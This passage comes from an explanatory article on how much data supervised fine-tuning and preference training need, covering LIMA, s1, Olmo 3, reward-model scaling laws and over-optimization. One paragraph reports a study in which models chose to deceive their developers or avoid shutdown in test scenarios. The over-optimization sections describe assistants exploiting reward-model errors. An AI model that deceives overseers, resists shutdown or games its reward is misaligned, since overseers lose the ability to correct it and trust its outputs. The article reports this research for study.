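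That last result is the main evidence that quantity matters little, but it is rather narrow. Every set came from the same site, so each doubling added more examples like those already in the set. The grade measured general helpfulness, and a judge may give a good grade to an answer that sounds helpful without checking whether it is right.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In other words, the base model can already write good answers, along with most other kinds of text on the internet, and SFT only makes it more likely to do so. If that is right, a fairly small set of demonstrations should be enough.

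The team's experiment with conversations fits this. LIMA was trained on 1,000 single-turn examples, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations it failed to do what the user asked within three exchanges. After the team added 30 example conversations and retrained the model, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The model probably already had some ability to hold a conversation, since 30 examples seem too few to teach it from scratch.

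Comparisons of models before and after SFT also support this. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that earlier research of this kind found that SFT mainly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens. The harm from demonstrations with unfamiliar facts is further support, since it suggests that SFT is a poor time to add knowledge.

### Skills that keep improving

LIMA's tests consisted mostly of open-ended prompts with no single right answer. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with answers that they could check. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of one task, or until the training set ran out, and then measured accuracy. In every case the results roughly followed a power law:

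$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is accuracy in percent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. The exponent $1/b$ says how fast accuracy grows. Among the smaller models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, it ran from 0.04 to 0.20. These are the values for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Exponent $1/b$ | Effect of ten times as many examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
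| Grade-school maths | 0.13 | Accuracy × 1.35 |
| Factual questions that take several steps | 0.13 | Accuracy × 1.34 |
| Following precise instructions, trained on similar prompts | 0.08 | Accuracy × 1.21 |
| Following precise instructions, trained on general prompts | 0.05 | Accuracy × 1.12 |
| Programming | 0.04 | Accuracy × 1.10 |

For grade-school maths, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. With 750 examples, the formula gives an accuracy of $19.47 \times 750^{0.13}$, or about 46%. With the full training set of 7,500, it gives about 62%, so ten times the data adds 16 percentage points. Doubling the accuracy would take about 200 times the data. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it would give accuracies above 100% beyond around 280,000 examples.

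The base model matters more than the number of examples. On the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B gets about 35% of the maths problems right after 100 examples, while the older Llama 2 7B, which had weaker pretraining, gets only about 21% after all 7,500.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the LIMA set and compared it with the same model trained on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths problems and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version 84% of the time and the maths version less than 1% of the time. It evidently favoured chatty, well-presented answers and gave little weight to correctness. Its preferences did agree with accuracy on the factual questions, but the maths result means that a high win rate can't show that a model has finished learning a skill.

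GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers into errors of format, reasoning and, for maths, arithmetic. As the training sets grew, format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. The format result agrees with LIMA's claim that a model can learn style from few examples, but the reasoning result conflicts with its broader claim that fine-tuning needs little data.

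A further experiment tested whether SFT can only draw on knowledge from pretraining. The team collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and used them to train both the base model and a version that had already learned to answer questions in steps. They then asked questions that required one more step than the news itself, such as who was the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. The base model got 37% right and the other version 55%, so the practice at reasoning in steps had carried over to new material. Both still made up events fairly often, however, so this was not a safe way to add facts.

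So SFT can keep improving a skill beyond the first few examples. It is less clear whether the extra examples create the skill. A base model may be able to do the arithmetic, but unreliably, and thousands of worked examples may just make it reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

### Task complexity

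Part of the trouble is that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so the two sides could look at the same curve and disagree about what it meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a definition that makes it possible to measure how much a base model lacks. A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance level $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that level:

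$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves grade-school maths problems at 90% accuracy without a pretrained model has to contain everything needed to read English, plan a solution and do the sums, so it is presumably very long. If the program can use the weights $\theta$ of a pretrained model without counting them towards its length, it only has to contain whatever is needed to get the model to solve the problems. Its minimum length is then the conditional complexity $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many tasks of practical interest $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small.

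Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways:

- A prompt with instructions or a few solved examples, which leaves the model's weights alone.
- A set of training examples, along with the code to fine-tune the model on them.
- A small set of extra weights to add to the model, known as an adapter.

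They used the model to compress the prompts and training examples, so the program only has to contain the information the model could not have predicted.

Before any adaptation, the study's three pretrained models, from the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 families, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school maths problems. A 4,358-bit program (545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard 100-point scale.

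The ability to solve arithmetic word problems can't fit into 545 bytes, so nearly all of it must already have been in the weights. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, so reaching this level of performance may not require any training. The models in the main experiments also had no advantage from later training, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues took the weights from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before the developers began to mix in more specialised data.

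Raising Olmo 3 32B's accuracy from 72.2% to 78.4% required a program about 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes). Much longer programs barely improved on that. At one bit per token, LIMA's whole set would compress to about 94 kilobytes. By this measure, its thousand long answers contain much more information than the model needs to start solving maths problems.

These results resolve much of the apparent conflict. A pretrained model can need very little information to do a task well but much more to do it as well as possible, and the power law describes those later gains. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same point in reply to Raghavendra's team, which is why their definition includes the performance level. They also decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial, so part of the earlier disagreement was about what "superficial" means.

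One of their results fits the hypothesis less well. The best accuracy they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3 3B on maths was 58.4%, with a program of more than 6 gigabytes. Starting from the version its developers had fully post-trained, they reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. They emphasise how much post-training shortened the programs, but it also raised the best accuracy by 24 points. Post-training may have added real ability, or there may be better ways to adapt the pretrained model that the team didn't find, since their method only gives upper limits on the program length needed. The developers had also included training problems for this test in their post-training data.

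A developer also can't use the length of a program to work out how many demonstrations to buy, because the length doesn't reflect the work of finding the program. Someone may have to try thousands of examples to find the few that work best.

### A thousand worked solutions, or a million

The same disagreement returned in 2025 over reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI and DeepSeek had built theirs with large-scale reinforcement learning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a competitive model with SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

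They began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google Gemini model write the reasoning and answer for each. After removing failed and badly formatted items, they dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. From these they sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with longer reasoning. To choose the small final set, they produced nearly 60 times as many solutions as they kept.

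The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, it scored 26.7%, and the new training raised that to 50%. On a broader set of 500 competition problems, its score rose from 84% to 92.6%.

An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, but the team kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. A model could learn from the full set to work at length, check itself and try another approach, even if it could hardly learn mathematics from so many wrong answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had seen so much reasoning in pretraining that the examples merely activated the ability, and they compare this to LIMA's hypothesis. LIMO, another project from 2025, argued something similar using about as many examples.

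Choosing the examples seems to have mattered. The chosen examples gave 50% on the AIME, while a random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. The paper calls this no substantial gain over the chosen examples, but the difference is a single problem, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set. The test was too small to rule out a sizeable benefit. On the 500 problems, the full set and the chosen examples scored almost the same, with an interval of about 2.5 points either way. This is better evidence for the paper's claim, although both models were already above 90%.

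The work attracted attention for another result, that the model's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning. The team could cut the reasoning short, or extend it by adding "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. Extending it raised the AIME score to 56.7%. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes the rise in accuracy mainly to cutting the reasoning short, and finds the same rise whether or not models were trained on such examples. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what the 1,000 solutions taught the model, and the jump from 26.7% to 50% is a better measure.

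Larger sets still produced better models:

| Model | Worked solutions | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting point for s1 | None | 26.7% |
| s1, without the added "Wait" | 1,000 | 50.0% |
| Sky-T1, 32 billion parameters | 17,000 | 43.3% |
| Bespoke, 32 billion parameters | 17,000 | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek's R1 distillation, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 | 72.6% |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke were trained on the same number of solutions but scored 20 points apart. Their solutions came from different models, so these scores depend on the teacher model as well as the amount of data. Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's 800,000.

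The OpenThoughts project used over a million worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. Its 7-billion-parameter model, OpenThinker3, scored 67.7% on the AIME in tests by the developers of Olmo 3, well above s1, which has more than four times as many parameters. The project collected 16 solutions for many of the questions, so the roughly 750,000 maths examples that Olmo 3's developers later took from it cover only about 47,000 problems.

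The s1 team started with a large model that already solved most competition problems and needed to learn to think for longer, whereas the OpenThoughts team wanted a small model to reason about as well as much bigger ones. A small model has less existing ability for fine-tuning to activate. Model size made a large difference when DeepSeek trained models of several sizes on the same 800,000 examples. In the Olmo 3 developers' tests, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 70.3% on the AIME and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.9%.

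Their targets differed too. Going from 27% to 50% takes relatively few examples, as the early gains did in grade-school maths. The next 20 points are likely to take far more, and covering programming and science as well as maths raises the number further.

Newer base models may also need fewer demonstrations because they have already seen many during pretraining. Olmo 3 was trained on instructions and worked reasoning in the last part of pretraining, which raised the base model's average maths score from 43.1 to 48.7. When a thousand SFT examples are enough for such a model, that count excludes the much larger number it saw earlier.

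### What the larger sets contain

Open SFT sets have grown enormously since LIMA, though not steadily. Collections with millions of examples already existed in 2023, but they consisted largely of academic language tasks. The sets that people used to build chat assistants were much smaller:

| Set | Year | Examples | Who wrote most of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | 2023 | 15,000 | People |
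| Alpaca | 2023 | 52,000 | A language model |
| LIMA | 2023 | 1,000 | People |
| s1 | 2025 | 1,000 | A language model |
| OpenThoughts3 | 2025 | Over 1 million | A language model |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2025 | 2,152,112 | Language models |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B version | 2025 | 2,268,468 | Language models |

The Allen Institute for AI made the last two, one for a model that answers directly and the other for a model that reasons first. Researchers were still building on the Instruct set in 2026. For example, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used it to prepare five sizes of Qwen model for the DPO experiments in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*.

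Machine-written answers made this growth affordable, but the contents of the Think set explain why anyone would want so many:

| Content of the Olmo 3 Think set | Examples | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, science and programming | 1,626,189 | 72% |
| Following precise instructions | 358,915 | 16% |
| Languages other than English, and general multilingual chat | 98,597 | 4% |
| Ordinary chat | 89,854 | 4% |
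| Safety | 89,642 | 4% |
| Working with tables | 4,981 | 0.2% |
| The model's own name and origin | 290 | 0.01% |

Ordinary chat, the subject of LIMA, makes up 4% of the dataset. Most of the rest trains skills where accuracy keeps rising with more examples. Only 290 examples cover who the model is and who made it.

The developers tested each other kind of data separately by adding up to 100,000 examples of it to 100,000 reasoning examples. Ordinary chat raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 19.0 to 38.5. Examples of precise instructions raised the score for following such instructions from 35.7 to 70.4, did not change the maths score, and lowered one programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Every kind of data helped with something, but one kind could seldom replace another. OpenThinker3, trained on more than a million reasoning examples, shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It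 matched Olmo 3 Think's SFT model at maths, but scored 32% on the safety tests, compared with the Olmo model's 66%.

More demonstrations can also make a model worse. When the Olmo 3 developers further trained a finished 7-billion-parameter SFT model on answers from Qwen 3 32B, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They suspect that the new answers were worse than those it had already learned from. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that much of the training on large, weakly filtered sets goes to text from which the model can learn little. Their position paper offers no new measurements of how much data is enough, but it doesn't contradict the approach of the Olmo developers, who filtered heavily and still had over two million examples.

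Even two million demonstrations leave a model's behavior largely unchanged in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on almost the same text. For one model, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model without added documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them.

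Both models then went through SFT on Olmo 3's Instruct set, followed by DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the other model did so 9% of the time. The Instruct set includes about 150,000 safety examples, but Tice and colleagues note that most involve users asking for dangerous or toxic material. Few show an AI system turning down a chance to deceive people or gain power.

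## How many comparisons does preference training need?

A reward model learns almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The developers of major assistants have collected between tens of thousands and more than a million. The reward model's accuracy often rises by a small, roughly constant amount each time the number of comparisons doubles. After the first tens of thousands, fresh answers, new prompts or more careful labels can help more than adding comparisons of the same kind.

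### Human comparison sets from 2020 to 2023

The table gives the sizes of four sets of human comparisons, as Meta's Llama 2 team counted them in 2023. The last column shows how often the better of the team's two reward models agreed with the human label on test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

| Set | Year | Comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, summaries | 2020 | 176,625 | 75.5% |
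| Anthropic, helpfulness | 2022 | 122,387 | 72.0% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 2022 | 43,966 | 74.7% |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | 63.2% for helpfulness, 64.5% for safety |

The largest set has the lowest accuracy, but this doesn't show that the extra data did harm, because accuracy depends heavily on how close the two answers in each comparison are, which varies between sets. Measuring the effect of more data requires enlarging the training set while keeping the test fixed.

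*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that in OpenAI's work on summaries, each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, up to 65,000 comparisons. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 adds only about 3%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) also found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising when the team stopped collecting comparisons, and the team took this as a sign that more annotation would help.

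Other datasets do not show this steady rise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons and found that, for most of them, using more of the data did not improve the reward model on most tasks. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data sometimes lowered the score. The results were the same for reward models of different sizes.

One possible reason is that new comparisons can repeat information already in the old ones. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of enlarging a training set. They had 11,000 maths questions and trained reward models on solutions labelled right or wrong. In some runs they used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In others they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions. For a training set of a given size, more questions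 consistently beat more solutions per question. These labels record correctness rather than preference, but the finding probably carries over, so a developer collecting another 10,000 comparisons should use new prompts.

### What the extra comparisons teach

Very large sets make it possible to see which abilities keep improving. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, built about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange by pairing two answers to the same question and treating the one with more net votes as the better. They trained Qwen models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and ran three kinds of test:

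- **Planted flaws:** one answer contained a factual error, or read well but missed the question. Models of every size kept improving with more data.
- **Checkable answers:** one answer was correct and the other wrong, in subjects such as maths and programming. The largest model improved on every test and the smallest on none.
- **Preferences:** people or an AI judge had simply liked one answer more. Models of every size soon stopped improving, and some got worse.

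The third result is awkward, since a reward model is supposed to learn preferences. Length partly explains it. Early in training, the model already agreed with 82% of the labels when the chosen answer was the longer one, but with only 57% when it was the shorter one. With more data, agreement stayed about the same when the longer answer was chosen, but rose with the logarithm of the amount of data when the shorter one was. A small set is enough to teach a model that longer answers usually win, and most of the remaining data teaches it the exceptions. The model then disagrees with judges who simply like long answers. When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest model mostly did better than the next largest, but more data still didn't help, and they did not determine why.

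They also trained reward models on three existing datasets of very different sizes, starting either from an ordinary language model or from one already trained on the forum votes. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's scores, corrected for style. Each cell gives the score when starting from the ordinary model, then the score when starting from the forum-trained one.

| Training set | Comparisons | Human preferences | Maths | Harmlessness |
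| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8, 66.7 | 69.9, 77.2 | 69.4, 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1, 66.9 | 72.8, 78.2 | 69.6, 68.4 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1, 68.9 | 79.4, 83.0 | 60.5, 60.0 |

With the ordinary start, the largest set scores about 3 points higher than the smallest on human preferences and 9 higher on maths, but 9 lower on harmlessness. The sets also differ in content, so these gaps can't be attributed to size alone. Still, 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators can be nearly as useful as 100,000 from another source. Training on the forum votes first helped most when the second set was small, so votes that people cast for other reasons can replace some paid annotation.

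### Why comparisons go stale

Comparisons between an assistant's answers stay valid as the assistant changes, but a reward model trained on them may be worse at ranking the new answers. Suppose an early version often ignores half of the user's question. A reward model can rank its answers fairly well by checking whether they cover everything. If a later version always covers everything, the reward model has to rank answers by accuracy or tone, which few of its training comparisons depended on.

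The Llama 2 team warned that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly in this way, so it collected comparisons in weekly batches. It trained five successive versions of the assistant with reinforcement learning or related methods. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had worked at a similar pace a year earlier. They first collected comparisons of answers from their initial models, then of answers picked out by an early reward model, and finally of answers from assistants retrained about once a week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained with the fresh data. The later comparisons also included more very good answers, which a reward model needs in order to learn to tell a good answer from an excellent one. Because the dataset was also growing, the team ran another experiment with the amount of data held fixed to check that freshness itself was helping.

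Meta collected new comparisons for Llama 3 in each of six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The models that wrote the answers could differ in their training data or strengths. Meta also asked for more complex prompts as the assistant improved, and aimed them at areas where it still did badly.

Old data can still be useful after new data is collected. The third version of Llama 2 was trained only on answers that the second version wrote and the reward model selected, and it got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which largely solved the problem.

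### Over-optimization

Fresh comparisons don't remove the danger of training too hard against an imperfect reward model. The assistant mostly gets better at first, but if training continues for long enough, its answers get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising, which is called over-optimization.

Measuring this with people is expensive because each point on the curve needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimized against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

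They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the assistant writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

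The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the answers improve at first, and $\gamma$ how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers, and falls back to zero when $d$ is 5. A more reliable reward model that halved $\gamma$ would double both the peak gain and the value of $d$ at which it occurs.

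Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is random error in the reward model's scores, which means that choosing the highest-scoring answer partly selects for answers scored too high by chance. Answers then improve less than their scores do, but this doesn't usually make them worse. When answers do get worse, it is mainly because they are unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length has stopped helping.

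More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave the same gold score as one, while one pass over four times as much data did substantially better. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had about the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

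Without a gold model, a developer can still look for warning signs. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained the assistant against only one of them. The two reward models agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. Then the one used to train the assistant began giving higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit errors specific to that reward model.

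The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what repeated collection is worth. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each. The total gain is then

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \gamma \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d) + \gamma d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of working in rounds. Going from one round to five adds $1.6\,\gamma d$, and going from five to ten adds only $0.7\,\gamma d$ more. These figures assume that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

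### The square-root-log law

Gao and colleagues could describe how the curve depends on the size of the reward model, but found no equally clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL budget, which is the furthest the assistant may move from the reference model. The greatest achievable gain in true score then grows roughly as

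$$\Delta \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. With few comparisons and a large KL budget, the data is the limit, and raising the budget only makes over-optimization more likely. If the budget is small and comparisons are plentiful, much of what the reward model has learned goes unused, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

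The proof uses a simplified world. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true score drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$, whatever its score. Someone compares $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the scores. The reference model picks among suitable answers without regard to score, so it gets the average. The trained model may use the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain over the reference model is at most

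$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ comes from the shape of the bell curve. Very good answers are rare under the reference model, so making them more likely uses up KL budget. Raising the average score by $\Delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2$, and shifting the whole curve by $\Delta$ achieves this minimum. With a budget of $K$, the average score can therefore rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

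$M$ limits the trained model's score because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gives an average score. The trained model can at best find the highest-scoring of the $2pM$ answers. The highest of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean when $N$ is large. On average, the best of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 draws lies 1.5, 2.5, 3.2 and 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

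To show that a gain of this order is possible, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once, which uses all $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The trained model then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. This covers far fewer answers, but taking the square root of a number only halves its logarithm, so for large sets the gain falls short of the limit by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. If the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, the trained model can rank answers by their share of wins. Each answer takes part in many comparisons, so the errors average out, and the same law holds once there is enough data.

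### The experiment behind the law

Aouad and colleagues then tested the law on language models. They took 1,000 varied prompts that users had written, generated 600 answers to each with a small Qwen model, and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, rather than people, labeled the pairs. The team trained Qwen reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

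To measure the gain, the researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Each reward model picked the best of $N$ answers, for many values of $N$ up to 8,192, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored the picks. The researchers recorded the highest average gain at any $N$ for each training set. They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the gains at ten training-set sizes $M$, comparing four choices of $f$. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself.

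The law also fitted well for the larger reward models, at 98.9% and 97.2%. Optimizing instead by weighting each answer according to its score gave nearly the same results. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fit was looser, at about 95% to 96%.

This is strong evidence that returns diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. A plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the first test and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ with the smallest reward model and noisy labels. The two curves differ little over this range, though the square root fit better for the larger reward models with noiseless labels.

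Taken at face value, the law makes extra comparisons look very expensive. The natural logarithm of 600 is 6.4 and that of 300,000 is 12.6, so the gain grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 600}} = \sqrt{\frac{12.6}{6.4}} \approx 1.4$$

Using 500 times as many comparisons raises the gain by about 40%. A developer would need about 60 billion comparisons to raise it by another 40%.

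The exact percentage is only a rough guide. The fitted curves include a free constant $a$, so the measured gains need not grow in this ratio. The example also leaves out $p$, the share of answers that suit a given prompt. If $p$ were 1%, $\log pM$ would rise from 1.8 to 8.0 and the gain would roughly double. Some evidence suggests $p$ is well below 1. Picking the best of 8,192 answers gives a KL divergence of about 8, which is the logarithm of about 3,000. If $p$ were 1 and the formula held exactly, the gain would have stopped growing at around 3,000 comparisons, but it kept growing up to 300,000.

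The larger comparison sets in the experiment also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts, and a developer who adds comparisons on the same prompts may gain less than the law predicts.

The largest simplification in Aouad and colleagues' study is that the same gold reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, so its scores were correct by definition. People can misread an answer, or prefer one that only looks right, and Gao and colleagues named this second source of over-optimization as the main omission from their own set-up. More comparisons won't correct an error that most annotators share. The theory also assumes that scores are independent and follow a bell curve, although the actual scores in the experiment were somewhat lopsided.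 Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training an assistant.

### Collecting comparisons during training

In practice, developers don't have to draw all their answers from a fixed model or choose all the pairs in advance. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested at Google DeepMind how much they can save by doing neither. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT and used up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison for each. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the annotators. They compared four ways of working:

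- **Offline:** collect every comparison on the starting model's answers, then train.
- **Periodic:** collect 25,600 comparisons, retrain on everything so far, and repeat with the new model's answers.
- **Online:** update the reward model and the assistant after every 64 comparisons.
- **Online with exploration:** do the same, but ask about the pair of answers whose outcome is most uncertain.

The last method added 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own estimate of the score. The assistant wrote 16 answers to a prompt, and the simulated annotator judged the pair on which the estimates differed most.

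All three alternatives beat offline collection. Online training with exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline training achieved with 200,000. Online training tends to collapse after a while, but the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so that training leaned slightly towards the model's own answers.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons collected in this way would be worth a billion collected offline. They got this figure by extrapolating two fitted curves, one of them to 5,000 times the largest set they tested. They measured the tenfold saving, but against offline collection, which is a weak baseline because Anthropic and Meta were already collecting in rounds. The simulated annotator both labelled the comparisons and judged the final models, so the experiment doesn't show how well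 the method works when annotators make human errors. With human annotators, training would also have to wait for each batch of labels.

### Tens of millions of pairs

Developers can also reuse existing comparisons instead of collecting new ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and built a process in which people and models worked together to check them.

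In the first stage, people verified a fairly small number of labels under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The team then trained a reward model and tested it on these verified pairs. For each mistake the model made, the team looked for up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked pool. A group of language models labelled those, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight cycles of training, testing and labelling, this stage had produced about a million pairs.

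The second stage used no further human labour. If the preference of the best reward model so far matched a pair's existing label, the pair could stay as it was. If not, the team used the language models to judge it again. The team also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs as another check. In the end they kept 26 million pairs.

The best reward model trained on these had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also compared adding checked and unchecked pairs, using an early version of the collection that had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set. Adding more checked pairs kept improving the model, and about 290,000 of them, 1.8% of the mixture, were enough to beat the earlier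 70-billion-parameter model.

The team also recovered many of the discarded pairs by swapping the chosen and rejected answers where the labels looked wrong. Adding these pairs improved the results further, raising the average for the final collection from 85.8 to 88.6. Evidently many of the original labels were reversed, which helps explain why adding unchecked pairs helped so little.

The human contribution mattered a great deal, but mainly because of how people worked. When language models checked the first batch without human examples, the average rose by only 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 when people did the checking. A separate test started from a score of 71.0 and varied what the annotators had to work with:

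| What annotators had | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No new annotation | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

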